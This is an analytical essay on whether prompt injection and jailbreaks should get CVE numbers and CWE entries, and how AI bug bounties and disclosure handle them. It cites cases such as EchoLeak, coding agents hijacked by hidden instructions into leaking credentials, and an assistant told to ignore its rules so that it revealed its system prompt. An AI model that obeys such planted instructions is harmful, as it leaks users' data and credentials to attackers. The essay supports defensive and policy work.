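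David C writes that SQL injection is now rare in websites. SecurityWeek's *MITRE Releases 2025 List of Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Vulnerabilities* reports that it came second in MITRE's 2025 ranking of the most dangerous weaknesses. These claims can both be true because the ranking doesn't measure how many websites have the flaw. It is based on newly published vulnerabilities in all kinds of software, including obscure products that few people install.

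Cross-site scripting, which came first in that ranking, is a worse name. Engineers at Microsoft coined it in early 2000 for an attack in which one website made a visitor's browser load a page from another site with the attacker's script in it. People now use it for a much wider class of attacks, many of which involve only one site. For example, an attacker can post a forum comment that runs as code in the browser of everyone who reads it. The name is abbreviated XSS because CSS already stood for Cascading Style Sheets.

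The poor name did little harm because it came to have a fixed meaning. CWE-79 has the formal title "Improper Neutralization of Input During Web Page Generation", followed by "Cross-site Scripting" in brackets. Anyone confused by the popular name can look up the number and see what the mistake is. A test file from MITRE (2026) shows that the new CWE format also lets editors tag an alternative name as "Attack-Focused", so the catalogue can record that a popular name describes an attack and not a mistake.

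"Prompt injection" may be a better name than "jailbreak" because it describes what happens, but OWASP, NIST and researchers use it to mean different things.

### What the standards did not settle

A catalogue can still be used incorrectly. In July 2026 the CVE Program (2026) held an online forum on using AI to find vulnerabilities. Obinna Okeke of Bowling Green State University presented research in which language models were better at telling whether code was vulnerable than at choosing the right CWE entry. They often found the right family of weakness but the wrong member of it. The models' answers were marked against labels from the US government's vulnerability database, and Okeke acknowledged that these labels might contain errors. CWE tries to limit bad matches by flagging some broad entries. For example, GCVE's *CWE-1390* lists "weak authentication" as allowed only with review, though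 155 vulnerabilities still refer to it.

Scores caused more trouble, because organisations treated severity as risk. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) made this policy in 2019 with *BOD 19-02*, a binding order that gave federal agencies 15 days to fix critical vulnerabilities on internet-facing systems and 30 days to fix high-severity ones. The CVSS score determined the category. CISA later added a note that the base score alone was not enough to set priorities.

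The base score doesn't account for whether anyone is exploiting the flaw. CISA's order *BOD 22-01* (2021) cites a study in which attackers had exploited fewer than 4% of known vulnerabilities, 42% of those on the day of disclosure. Attackers also combine medium- and low-scoring flaws, using one to get in and the next to gain more control. The order therefore created a catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities and usually allowed two weeks to fix each new one. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* (2026) cites research that found choosing what to fix by CVSS severity alone was no better than choosing at random. Its author, a security practitioner, expects the jailbreak scores that AI companies are now drafting to have similar limits.

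On 10 June 2026 CISA replaced both orders with CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026), which doesn't use the CVSS score to set deadlines. It asks four questions:

- Can the public reach the affected system?
- Is the vulnerability in the catalogue of known exploited ones?
- Can an attacker automate every step of the attack?
- Would the attacker get partial or total control?

This is a version of SSVC (Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization), a decision tree that leads to an action instead of a number. SecurityWeek's *CISA Directs Federal Agencies to Prioritize Security Patches Based on Risk* explains that an agency has three days to fix a flaw if the system is publicly exposed, attackers already exploit the flaw, and they can either automate the attack or gain total control. Less urgent combinations get 14 or 60 days. The least urgent can wait for the next major upgrade, according to Inside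 Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk*, and taking a system off the internet can extend its deadline. Two agencies can therefore have different deadlines for the same vulnerability, which a single base score could not justify. Agencies must follow the new deadlines from 7 December 2026, according to FedRAMP (2026), the government's programme for certifying cloud services.

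The decision tree needs data that may not exist for many CVE numbers. CISA says it publishes answers to the last three questions for every CVE number, but Garrity, in *Helping Federal Agencies Meet CISA’s Accelerated Remediation Timelines*, puts the coverage at only 45.8%. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells data to fill the gap.

Another criticism is more relevant to AI assistants. SecurityWeek quotes Kevin Greene of the security company BeyondTrust, who welcomes the move away from CVSS but says the tree covers only the component with the flaw. It leaves out whether an attacker could get from there to more powerful accounts. That would matter most in case C, where the danger comes from what the assistant is allowed to read and send.

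All of this depends on the original CVE list. CISA adds a flaw to its catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities only if it has a CVE number, reliable evidence of exploitation and a clear remedy. At the July forum, Jerry Gamblin of Empirical Security argued that CVE exists to solve a naming problem, so a growing list doesn't prove that security is getting worse. Ray Carney of the security company Tenable said that a CVE record shows that a vulnerability exists but not whether an organisation should fix it first. That is close to what Mann and Christey proposed in 1999. But when a deadline depends on a flaw having a CVE number, the decision to assign one affects more than the flaw's name.

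### Where the comparison with prompts breaks down

David C objects to the comparison with SQL injection mainly because of how the flaws are fixed. The standard defences against cross-site scripting and buffer overflows, like those against SQL injection, keep data and instructions apart. Some ARM processors, for example, tag areas of memory by purpose and enforce the separation. Programmers can also repair an ordinary confused deputy, but David C calls a language model "inherently confusable" because it has no equivalent repair.

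The title of CWE-1427, "Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting", follows the same formula as the catalogue's entries for SQL injection and cross-site scripting. It suggests that a proper way of neutralising the input exists and that the builder failed to use it. But if David C is right, every application that gives outside text to a model has this weakness to some degree, however careful the builder was. Training can make attacks succeed less often, but it doesn't give the builder a faulty line of code to correct.

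David C endorses a design rule that came out of a discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista. When a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's level. An assistant reading a stranger's email then couldn't forward the user's mail, because the stranger has no right to do that. This fixes case C by limiting the assistant's permissions, but it leaves the model as easy to confuse as before and makes the assistant less useful. If an application can't work under such limits and its owner can't accept the remaining risk, David C thinks it may be a bad use for a language model.

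The lack of a fix need not prevent agreement on names, since Mann and Christey didn't require one. Other conditions matter more for agreement, and prompts meet them less well than the phf flaw did.

CVE could borrow a rough consensus on what counts as a single flaw from existing tools, but Damianakis and Psounis found that public datasets of prompt injections share no standard categories. The old counting rules don't help much with case A either. If all jailbreaks of one version of a model are the same type of flaw, they share a single, uninformative number. If each wording that works gets its own number, the list never ends, because a user can always rephrase the request. David C makes the same point about filters that block known phrases.

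It's also easier to agree on names when everyone can see that something has gone wrong. No one thought strangers should be able to run commands on a web server through an online phone book. But model developers disagree about what a model should refuse, and a developer can change its policy between versions. In case B, the shop's refund rule is in a system prompt that outsiders usually can't see, so a researcher who gets a late refund can't be sure whether the bot broke a rule or the shop allows late refunds.

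Finally, somebody has to be responsible for the repair. Who that is is clear enough in cases A and B, but in case C the model developer and the application builder can each say the other is responsible. Whether case C does any damage also depends on the permissions and settings the builder or user chose. Such cases resemble the insecure configurations that MITRE set aside in 2000.

Case C is still the easiest of the three to fit into the existing system. It has a named product, a victim who never agreed to the loss, and usually a specific route by which data gets out, which the builder can close, as Superhuman did. David C's argument applies to the underlying weakness, which may be permanent, but a vulnerability in one email assistant can have a number and a fix with a release date.

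## When does an attack by prompt enter the public list of vulnerabilities?

A flaw like the one in case C, where an email assistant forwards private messages to a stranger, normally qualifies for a CVE number. The jailbroken chatbot in case A normally doesn't qualify, and the shop bot in case B may or may not. CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs), the organisations that assign the numbers, must decide using general rules that mention AI only once.

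### The rules for assigning a number

The current version of the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) took effect on 25 August. By its definition, a product has a vulnerability if someone can exploit at least one of its weaknesses to harm confidentiality (private data leaks), integrity (someone changes data without permission) or availability (a system stops working). The definition also covers conditions that allow "the violation of an explicit or implicit security policy", which is much broader. Behaviour with no security impact should not count.

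The CNA with the most appropriate scope, usually the product's supplier, has the first chance to assign a number. It should assign one if it has reasonable evidence of a vulnerability within its scope and the flaw is public or soon will be. The CNA should also make the flaw public if it could cause significant harm or if other people need to act on it.

A supplier's refusal to number a flaw isn't final. If the flaw is already public and the supplier declines or doesn't answer within 72 hours, a supervising organisation called a Root must decide whether a vulnerability exists. If one does, the Root must tell another CNA to assign the number. If the flaw isn't public yet and the supplier says there is no vulnerability, the finder has to use the dispute process.

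The CVE Program's *CVE CNA Workshop Meeting Notes 2024* (2024) record one participant's comment that nobody can really block a CVE number. A CNA can decline to write the record, but someone else will write it, and the CNA can then dispute it. Minutes of the CVE Board, which oversees the programme, describe a case in which a vendor did not accept a researcher's report as a vulnerability, and a second CNA took up the report and eventually published the record.

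Rule 4.2.3 forbids CNAs to use the type of technology, such as cloud computing or AI, as the sole basis for deciding whether to assign a CVE number. The rule dates from 2024, when it was numbered 4.2.2.4 and the CVE Program summarised it for CNAs as meaning that nothing is automatically excluded. A CNA therefore can't refuse a number just because the product is a chatbot. It can still refuse because the attack had no security impact, which is the usual difficulty with jailbreaks.

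### Applying the rules to the three cases

In case A, the attacker gets some text, but no private data leaks, the service keeps running, and the attacker gains no access to anything else. The case therefore fits neither of the rules' specific examples of security impact, which are an attacker gaining access and a target becoming less available. The finder could still argue that the developer's refusals are a security policy, since a ban on weapon-making instructions protects the public.

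In August, the CVE Program also reworded a rule that counts against case A. Under this rule, getting past a detection or exploit-mitigation technique that is inherently imperfect should not count as a vulnerability. Content filters and refusal training seem to fit that description, though the rule doesn't name them. There are exceptions for a technique that is fundamentally ineffective and for a specific flaw in how someone implemented it. For example, if a filter stopped checking messages above a certain length, a finder could report that as a flaw in the filter. The finder would have a weaker claim if the filter merely failed to recognise a story.

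The first exception could cause disputes. A finder could cite the success of adaptive attacks in *The Attacker Moves Second* to argue that a particular defence is fundamentally ineffective.

These rules mostly use "should" rather than "must", so a CNA could assign a number to a jailbreak without violating them. If a model developer called a jailbreak of its own model a vulnerability, other CNAs should agree. A CNA that can't decide whether a flaw is a vulnerability after a reasonable effort should assign a number.

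The CNA would then have to decide how many CVE numbers to assign. Under the current test, flaws get separate numbers if they can be fixed independently, and a CNA that isn't sure should use a single number. A developer can't easily train a model to resist one wording without affecting how it responds to others, so all jailbreaks of one model version would probably share a single, uninformative number.

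In case B, if the bot used a tool to issue the refund, a customer has made it change the shop's accounts without permission, which harms integrity. The Chevrolet dealership's bot only wrote that it agreed to a sale, so a security impact is much harder to find there.

Whether the same conversation with the same bot qualifies can also depend on how the shop set the bot up. Suppose the shop bought the bot from a company that supplies thousands of shops, and the bot can issue unlimited refunds by default. CNAs should treat insecure default settings as vulnerabilities, and the other shops could learn of the problem from the public list. But if this shop's own staff turned on unlimited refunds, and the product's documentation explains that setting well, a CNA should not treat their choice as a vulnerability.

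Case C is a clear loss of confidentiality in a named product. The main question is whether the number belongs to the email assistant or to the model inside it. When products become vulnerable by using another product's functionality, the assignment under the rules depends on whether that functionality can be used securely. If it can, each product that uses it insecurely gets its own number. If it can't, one number covers them all. A CNA that isn't sure should assign separate numbers.

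The CVE number should go to the assistant, even though David C's argument that models are inherently confusable might seem to support a single number for every application. David C also recommends reducing a model's privileges while it reads a stranger's text. An assistant built that way could use the same model without leaking mail, so the model can be used securely, at least against this attack. The lack of a complete fix for the model doesn't change this, because CNAs should assign numbers whether or not a fix exists.

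### CWE-1427 and its exceptions

A CVE record must also give the vulnerability's type or cause, preferably as an entry in the CWE catalogue of weaknesses. The obvious choice for prompt injection is CWE-1427, which Max Rattray of the security company Praetorian submitted in 2024. MITRE's *CWE-1427* describes a product that builds prompts from outside data in such a way that the model cannot tell a user's input from the developer's directives. The entry is a subtype of command injection, the weakness behind the phf flaw.

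The entry's first example, in the version MITRE published in January 2026, is a program that asks a chatbot to explain the difference between two CWE entries. An attacker adds a request for a pirate poem about parrots after the second entry's number. MITRE suggests checking that each input consists only of "CWE-" followed by digits. This works because the program needs only two entry numbers from its users. The same check wouldn't help an email assistant, which has to accept whatever people write in emails.

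In the second example, a user gets a joke-telling bot to repeat a secret token from its system prompt. MITRE first suggests adding an instruction not to reveal the token, then says it would be better to keep secrets out of the prompt altogether. The second suggestion is much safer, because injections are designed to override instructions in the system prompt.

In its mapping note, which helps people choose an entry for a vulnerability, MITRE says CWE-1427 is for improper neutralisation while a prompt is being built. If the main concern is jailbreaking, or prompts that draw on third-party sources that nobody should have trusted (as in indirect prompt injection), "the root cause might be a different weakness". This makes case C hard to classify, because the entry's own description also covers data from outside sources such as Wikipedia.

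CNAs vary in how they classify indirect injection. GCVE's *Common Weakness Enumeration* shows a record for Theia, a platform for building programming tools, in which files in a malicious code repository could replace the AI assistant's system instructions. The record lists both CWE-1427 and CWE-829 (including functionality from an untrusted source). Other records of indirect injection list only CWE-1427.

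The mapping note still directs jailbreaks and some indirect injections to other entries without listing which ones. Version 5.0 of the catalogue, released in October 2026, added 16 weaknesses, and the one MITRE singles out concerns differences between a chip's simulated and actual behaviour. The change log for CWE-1427 itself, on the *CWE-1427* page kept by CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, records only revised examples.

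Some older entries may fit. MITRE's *Weaknesses Related to AI/ML Products*, an April 2026 selection of entries, includes CWE-1426, for products that don't properly check a generative model's output against the intended "security, content, or privacy policy". Case A fits this quite well, since a chatbot that produces forbidden content has failed to enforce a content policy. The selection also includes CWE-250, for software that runs with more privileges than it needs, which would suit the assistant's permission to send mail in case C.

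But a flaw doesn't qualify for a CVE number just because the weakness catalogue has an entry for it. The output check in case A may be a weakness even though the jailbreak lacks the security impact that would make it a vulnerability. MITRE also acknowledges that common attacks on AI are still hard to separate from the weaknesses they exploit.

### OpenAI's policy

OpenAI is a CNA for its own products and services. In its CVE policy, OpenAI (2025) excludes "AI model safety vulnerabilities", including jailbreaks, and asks people to report them through other channels. It assigns CVE numbers only to important, exploitable flaws that outsiders report. It generally does so for flaws in software it distributes but not for flaws on its own servers.

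Excluding jailbreaks fits the most natural reading of the CVE rules. The exclusion of server-side flaws matters more for prompt injection, because an injection that makes ChatGPT leak a user's data would often be such a flaw. Leaving these flaws out is practical because OpenAI can fix its own servers without users installing anything, and a company's security staff would have one fewer record to read.

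However, the CVE rules forbid CNAs to reject a flaw only because the product is a cloud service, and they provide a tag for records about products that exist only as hosted services. The word "generally" in OpenAI's policy leaves room for exceptions, but under the CVE rules a server-side flaw should have a number unless there is another reason to exclude it. Users may also want to know that their data could have leaked, even if they can't do anything about the flaw.

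OpenAI's policy may also make it easier for a Root to act. If a flaw is public and the supplier has already documented that it won't assign a number, the finder doesn't have to wait 72 hours before a Root takes up the case. This could help the finder of a public injection flaw in ChatGPT. It would help much less with a jailbreak, because the Root would still have to decide that the jailbreak was a vulnerability.

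Other companies do assign CVE numbers to flaws in hosted AI services. EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711), which the security company Aim Security disclosed in June 2025, is the best-known real example of case C. An attacker could send an email with hidden instructions that could later make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak internal data, without the user clicking on anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers and still gave it a CVE number. Under OpenAI's general policy, a similar flaw in ChatGPT would probably not have received one.

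### Should models have numbers of their own?

NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* argues against assigning CVE numbers to flaws in models. It divides most of the proposed records into three groups: flaws in the software around a model, tampering with a model or its data before delivery, and statistical behaviour that all models share. It puts jailbreaks in the third group because, in NVIDIA's view, the model is computing outputs as it was trained to, and the application has failed to detect or limit hostile requests.

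NVIDIA proposes testing whether the model failed at its intended function in a way that violates a security property, and whether the problem is specific enough to that model for an identifying number to help people find and fix it. NVIDIA thinks the answer to both is almost always no, so a record would only repeat that models are susceptible to a known kind of attack. The possible exception is a model that someone has deliberately poisoned during training so that a hidden trigger changes its behaviour, because people can identify that particular file and stop using it.

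The second test is a good one, because a record that reads "users can jailbreak this model" gives a security team nothing to do. NVIDIA's comparison with SQL injection is weaker. NVIDIA argues that the flaw there lies in the application that passes unsafe queries to the database, not in the database. But a model has no equivalent of the parameterised query, and the builder of a chatbot that only answers questions from the public may have no permissions left to remove.

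Some people want shared identifiers for more than flaws in applications. The security company Zafran argues in *No CVE No Problem* that without them, flaws take longer to fix after they are discovered. If researchers describe the same way of poisoning training data differently, defenders have more trouble writing detection rules and agreeing on deadlines. MITRE's security staff had the same problem with NFS flaws in the 1990s. This is a reason to give flaws in models common names, though they wouldn't have to be CVE numbers.

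The case for CVE numbers is stronger for models that people download. A developer can fix a serious flaw for everyone by replacing the model if it runs only on the developer's own servers, but it can't replace thousands of copies on other companies' machines. Those companies need to know which version is affected and whether a safer one exists, and CVE records normally include this information. NVIDIA accepts this reasoning for poisoned models, and the same reasoning could apply to any flaw that is much worse in one version than in others.

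Amazon's record for Kiro Web, a hosted coding service, gives both sides some support. Until the end of October 2026, hostile content that the service's agent repeated to a user could let an attacker run commands in that user's workspace. Amazon wrote that this could happen in combination with "specific models such as DeepSeek v3.2, GLM-5, MiniMax M2.1", and named two more. As NVIDIA would expect, Amazon listed its own application as the affected product and fixed the flaw without customers having to do anything.

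But the choice of model evidently mattered, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that such flaws are the same for all models. The models appear only in the record's description, so another company that uses GLM-5 in its own coding tool wouldn't find the record by searching for GLM-5 in the list of affected products.

The CVE Program has been trying to produce clearer guidance. Its AI Working Group, formed in August 2024, surveyed its members about which cases should receive CVE numbers. The CVE Program (2025) described the results as surprisingly mixed. The group published a blog post on the subject in February 2025, and by October it had drafted a playbook for organisations that release products containing AI. The playbook covers prompt injection among other flaws.

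Minutes of the CVE Board (2025) record the group's view, close to NVIDIA's, that most problems arise in applications of models, not in the models themselves. The Board wanted the playbook to distinguish more precisely between vulnerabilities, weaknesses and exploits, and had not decided whether to publish it as a white paper or a blog post. It isn't clear whether the playbook has come out since. When MITRE published its selection of AI weaknesses in April 2026, it still cited the February 2025 blog post as the CVE guidance.

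### What the records contain

These are some of the records that list CWE-1427. The first comes from GCVE's *CWE 1427*, the next four from a later version of the same list, *CWE-1427*, and the last three from CIRCL.

| Record | Product | What an attacker could do |
|---|---|---|
| CVE-2024-3303 | GitLab, a platform for software projects | Extract the contents of a private issue (a page for tracking a task or problem) |
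| CVE-2026-96893 | GitLab | Add text to an AI agent's instructions, which could cause commands to run in other users' names |
| CVE-2026-78379 | Amazon Strands Agents Tools | Run code without the human approval that the tool normally requires |
| CVE-2026-77931 | MoviePilot, an open-source program | Run commands on the host machine through a web page that the assistant reads |
| CVE-2026-75130 | Context7, which supplies documentation to coding agents | Steal credentials and delete files on a user's machine |
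| CVE-2026-136267 | Amazon Kiro Web | Run commands in a subscriber's workspace |
| CVE-2026-126767 | OpsTree REMS, a monitoring product with a chat assistant | Read the hidden system prompt |
| CVE-2026-124158 | IBM i, an operating system | Run code with administrator privileges |

The affected product is never a model on its own. In most of these records, the attacker gets data or control of a machine, and the supplier can change the product to prevent it. GitLab's first record resembles case C because private information leaks through an assistant. MoviePilot's record shows what can happen when an assistant has more powerful tools than email.

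The REMS record is nearest to case A. A logged-in user tells the assistant to ignore its rules, and the assistant reveals its system prompt. The attack uses no tools and leaks nobody else's files, and an onlooker could easily call it a jailbreak. It may have a vulnerability number because the system prompt was supposed to be confidential, whereas a recipe for a weapon isn't confidential information held by the chatbot.

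OWASP would put the REMS flaw under hidden context exposure, separately from prompt injection. VulnCheck, which assigned the number, called it prompt injection and listed only CWE-1427. It rated the flaw medium severity and noted that an attacker could use the prompt to prepare further injections. VulnCheck isn't the product's supplier, so a supplier's own policy doesn't always determine what enters the list.

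The IBM record appears to be a mistake. It describes a program that calls a library without specifying exactly where to find it, which lets an attacker substitute other code, and it doesn't mention a language model. The person filling in the form may have typed an extra digit when they meant CWE-427, the entry for programs that search for files in places an attacker can control.

### What a count of records can show

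In early December 2026, CIRCL listed 32 vulnerabilities that referred to CWE-1427. CNAs published 48,171 CVE records of all kinds in 2025, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA* (2026). These counts alone are not enough to conclude that prompt injection is a tiny problem, or that the list has hardly begun to cover it.

The 32 records show that several CNAs treat some prompt injections as ordinary vulnerabilities, but not how many such flaws exist. The count wrongly includes at least one record, IBM's, and probably misses many more flaws. OpenAI generally leaves out server-side flaws. A CNA can also follow MITRE's mapping note and file an indirect injection under another entry, or classify it by its result, such as command injection. A search for CWE-1427 alone would then miss it.

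The count also depends on how hard each company looks for flaws and how many it publishes. A GitLab employee found the flaw listed as CVE-2026-96893, and GitLab assigned the number. OpenAI's policy covers only flaws that outsiders report. GitLab's products could therefore look worse in the list even if they were as secure as OpenAI's.

Growth over time is also hard to measure. GCVE listed 19 records for CWE-1427 in mid-October, but part of the difference from CIRCL's 32 could come from how the two sites collect records. An increase could also mean that more CNAs have learned to use an entry that is only two years old. *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs* (Maugeri, 2025) used a system of several AI agents to sort records from 2021 to 2025 into flaws unrelated to AI, flaws in AI supply chains and attacks on AI itself. This broader approach can find injections filed under the wrong entry,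 but not flaws that never received a CVE number.

The count is least informative about jailbreaks. CNAs have good reason to leave out most cases like A, so the near absence of jailbreaks from the list reflects how a vulnerability is defined, not how often jailbreaks succeed.

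## Where does a finder report each kind of flaw, and what happens next?

Someone who finds a flaw in an AI product can report it even if it never gets a CVE number. Many companies run bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reports of flaws, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google exclude most jailbreaks from their public ones. The finder therefore has to decide what kind of flaw it is before reporting it, and that choice can affect both the payment and which team reads the report.

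### Reporting a jailbreak

OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty excludes jailbreaks like case A, where a user talks a plain chatbot into producing forbidden content, even though the company opened the program in March 2026 for abuse and safety problems that don't count as security vulnerabilities (OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI won't pay for getting a model to use rude language or to return information that a search engine would easily find. It may accept other flaws that lead directly to user harm if they have "actionable, discrete remediation steps". Most jailbreaks wouldn't meet that condition, because no single fix stops users from rephrasing a request.

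OpenAI pays for some jailbreaks in private campaigns that researchers apply to join. OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) offered $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak, meaning one prompt that got GPT-5 to answer all ten of a set of biology and chemistry safety questions without triggering moderation. The first team to do this using several prompts could earn $10,000. A fixed set of questions avoids arguments about what counts as success, and choosing the participants limits who learns which prompts work.

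Anthropic's public bounty covers flaws in its infrastructure and code. The May 2026 version of the policy excludes jailbreaks, harmful content and hallucinations, and gives a separate email address for reporting them, with no promise of payment. Like OpenAI, Anthropic has also run invitation-only programmes. Its *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* describes one that began in May 2025 to test the filters on Claude Opus 4. At the same time, Anthropic began accepting reports of universal jailbreaks for biological threats, even if the reporter had only come across them on social media or public forums.

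Google (2023) excluded harmful answers that were already available online. The AI bounty Google launched in October 2025 excludes jailbreaks, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*. Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules*, from an older programme, state that a security vulnerability requires a fix, but a risk of abuse often comes from a feature that Google wants to keep, so the company tries to limit misuse at scale instead. This rationale would fit case A, because writing fiction on request is such a feature.

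### Reporting the shop's bot

In case B, a customer talks a shop's bot into a late refund. The finder should tell the shop, or the company that supplied the bot if the bot's default settings allowed the refund. None of these programmes is a natural place to report it. Even if the bot runs on an OpenAI model, the Safety Bug Bounty is a poor fit, because it covers OpenAI's own products and a late refund breaks none of OpenAI's rules.

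The shop can fix this without coordinating with anyone, but other shops with the same bot may never hear of the problem.

### Reporting an injection

Case C, where a stranger's email makes an assistant forward private messages, has a better chance of earning a reward, though the label "prompt injection" can mislead the finder about whether it qualifies. SecurityWeek lists prompt injections among the exclusions from Google's AI bounty. Yet OODA Loop's *Google's AI bounty program pays bug hunters up to $30K* gives two prompt injections as examples of qualifying bugs. One makes Google Home unlock a door. The other, which is almost the same as case C, summarises all of someone's email and sends the summary to the attacker.

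These accounts are consistent if Google excludes prompt injection alone but pays for its effects. A finder might then earn nothing for showing only that Gemini followed a hidden instruction, but could qualify by using the same technique to extract email from a test account. Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward* reports a top base reward of $20,000, or $30,000 with multipliers.

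OpenAI's safety programme explicitly covers attacks in which a third party's text hijacks a user's agent and makes it do something harmful or leak sensitive information. The attack must work at least 50% of the time. This threshold makes reports easier to check, but it's a poor measure of danger. If an injection works one time in ten and each attempt is independent, an attacker who sends ten emails has about a 65% chance of succeeding at least once. As models become harder to inject, more of the remaining attacks will fall below the threshold.

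The reward also depends on which programme takes the report. According to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*, the safety programme pays up to $7,500, for consistently reproducible, high-severity issues that come with clear recommendations for fixing them. The security programme pays much more. Pogorelec (2026), in *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*, describes the increase that OpenAI announced in November:

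- Critical flaws in core products such as ChatGPT can earn a base reward of up to $30,000.
- Exceptional critical flaws can earn up to $100,000, or $172,000 with bonuses.
- The midpoints of the ranges for medium, high and critical flaws more than quadrupled on average.

OpenAI may move a report between its safety and security programmes "depending on scope and ownership". If the safety programme's maximum reward hasn't changed, a finder could earn four times as much, before bonuses, for an injection that the security programme treats as a critical flaw. Finders therefore have a reason to describe an injection as a failure of access control whenever they can.

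Anthropic's policy doesn't mention prompt injection. It covers code but excludes problems with "model content and responses". Case C involves both, since the model responds badly to a stranger's text and the code then lets it send the mail. Anthropic requires a working proof of concept, so the finder would do best to demonstrate the leak. It also pays only one bounty for several vulnerabilities with the same underlying cause. That is reasonable for ordinary bugs, but if Anthropic regarded the model's confusion of data with instructions as the cause, someone who later found a new way to steal data might get nothing.

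The researcher Aonan Guan reported much the same attack to Anthropic, Google, and GitHub, which Microsoft owns. The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet* describes how Guan hid instructions in text that coding agents read as they work, such as the title of a proposed change to a program. Anthropic's agent ran the commands and posted the resulting credentials in a public comment. Google's agent published its own access key. For GitHub's Copilot agent, Guan hid the instructions in a comment that people reading the page couldn't see.

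Anthropic received the report in October 2025 and asked whether the attack could steal more sensitive credentials. When Guan showed that it could, Anthropic raised the flaw's severity rating from 9.3 to 9.4 out of 10. It then added a warning to its documentation and paid $100, which seems very little for a flaw rated so highly. The May 2026 policy offers the same amount for reports that lead only to a change in documentation. If Anthropic applied a similar rule in 2025, it based the payment on the remedy it chose rather than on the damage an attacker could do.

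GitHub first called its flaw a "known issue" that it couldn't reproduce, then paid $500 in March 2026. Google paid an undisclosed amount. None of the three companies published an advisory or assigned a CVE number, so people using older versions might never learn of the risk. The Next Web attributes the silence partly to the lack of an established framework for disclosing flaws in AI agents. That only partly excuses the companies, because Microsoft had already given a CVE number to EchoLeak, an injection in its email assistant, in 2025, and any of them could have published a page telling users to update.

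### When may the finder publish?

Anthropic asks finders not to reveal even the existence of a flaw to anyone else until it gives written permission. OpenAI asks them to keep the details private while it works on a fix, and will then agree a disclosure timetable with them. Both companies aim to acknowledge a report within three business days, but neither policy sets a date after which the finder can publish without the company's agreement. A finder who publishes early may lose the company's promise not to sue.

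These rules assume that one company will issue one patch and that everyone can safely discuss the flaw soon afterwards. EchoLeak fitted that pattern because Microsoft could fix it alone and the finder could then explain it publicly. Case C will usually work the same way if the builder can close the route through which the mail leaks.

A jailbreak may never be fully fixed, because a reader can reword the published prompt. A published jailbreak is also easier to use than a published software flaw. Anyone with an account can paste in the prompt, whereas an attacker exploiting a software flaw usually still has to find an unpatched machine and write working code.

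The same jailbreak may work on other companies' models. People used the August 2026 technique against both Grok and Gemini. Anthropic says it will never try to stop researchers from reporting similar vulnerabilities to other organisations, but the finder still has to contact each company separately. Publishing once the first company has responded leaves the other companies' models exposed, while waiting for all of them lets the slowest company set the publication date.

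Ordinary software flaws also sometimes need fixes from several vendors. The Hacker News' *Malicious .git Configs Can Make Claude, Codex, Cursor, and Other AI Agents* (2026) reports eight related flaws that let a downloaded project run commands through seven AI coding agents. Four still had no patch when the details came out in September, but each vendor had a specific piece of code to repair.

A finder could publish a jailbreak's success rate without the prompt. This reduces the risk that others will copy the jailbreak, but other researchers can't check the result and customers can't test their own products. The private campaigns work better for the most dangerous subjects, because the developer sees the prompts and the public doesn't. However, they do little for someone who finds a jailbreak between campaigns or wasn't accepted into one.

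### The flaw in Cursor

Disclosure can also fail when the company doesn't accept responsibility for the flaw. Cursor is a code editor with a built-in AI assistant. It uses Git, a program that tracks changes to code. On Windows, Cursor looked for Git in several places, including the project folder the user had just opened. If that folder contained a malicious program called git.exe, Cursor ran it without asking the user.

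The security company Mindgard demonstrated this by renaming the Windows Calculator and putting it in a project. Calculator windows kept appearing while the project was open. Mindgard says in *Cursor 0day*, published on 14 July 2026, that it reported the flaw on 15 December 2025 and received no confirmation. When it eventually reached Cursor's head of security, it learned that a failure in Cursor's automation had kept the report out of the normal process at HackerOne, a bug bounty platform.

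Mindgard submitted the report again, and this time it was closed as out of scope. When Mindgard objected, HackerOne reopened it, reproduced the flaw and passed the details to Cursor. Further requests for updates went unanswered, so Mindgard published the details, saying that the latest version it had tested was still vulnerable.

In *Addressing the recent Mindgard report*, Cursor said that customers share responsibility for security because they decide which projects, prompts and outside content to bring into the editor. Its bounty generally excludes flaws that depend on malicious material already being there. Cursor also pointed out that the attack worked only on Windows and only with a file of exactly that name, and that customers could turn on the Workspace Trust setting to restrict unfamiliar projects. It accepted blame for not telling Mindgard its decision promptly.

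Mindgard's *Does This Sound Like an Acceptable Zero Day Response?* replies that Workspace Trust is off by default, and that its restricted mode disables the AI features people bought Cursor for. Mindgard also argues that a company may decide which reports earn a reward, but that this doesn't settle whether customers should get a fix. This second argument is stronger, because Cursor could have refused to pay and still repaired the code in January.

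It was hard to find out when Cursor fixed the flaw. It's FOSS's *Cursor AI's Silence on a Critical Flaw Jeopardizes Millions of Users* quotes an early statement that the company was "addressing this". Ofonagoro (2026), in *Cursor Quietly Patches High-Severity Git Vulnerability*, reports that Cursor released a patch shortly before Mindgard published. A customer who posted a *Request for official public advisory or changelog entry* on Cursor's forum had seen press reports that dated the patch to 13 July, one day before publication. Mindgard's account and the press reports could both be right if the patch came out after Mindgard's last test.

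The confusion caused problems for the customer, whose security team had suspended the use of Cursor and wouldn't accept news stories as evidence of a fix. The customer's own tests suggested that the planted file no longer ran, but Cursor still referred to Workspace Trust in its statement. In August, Cursor updated the statement to confirm that it had changed the code and to recommend version 3.13.25 or later. Cursor replied in the same thread that the complaint about its communication was fair.

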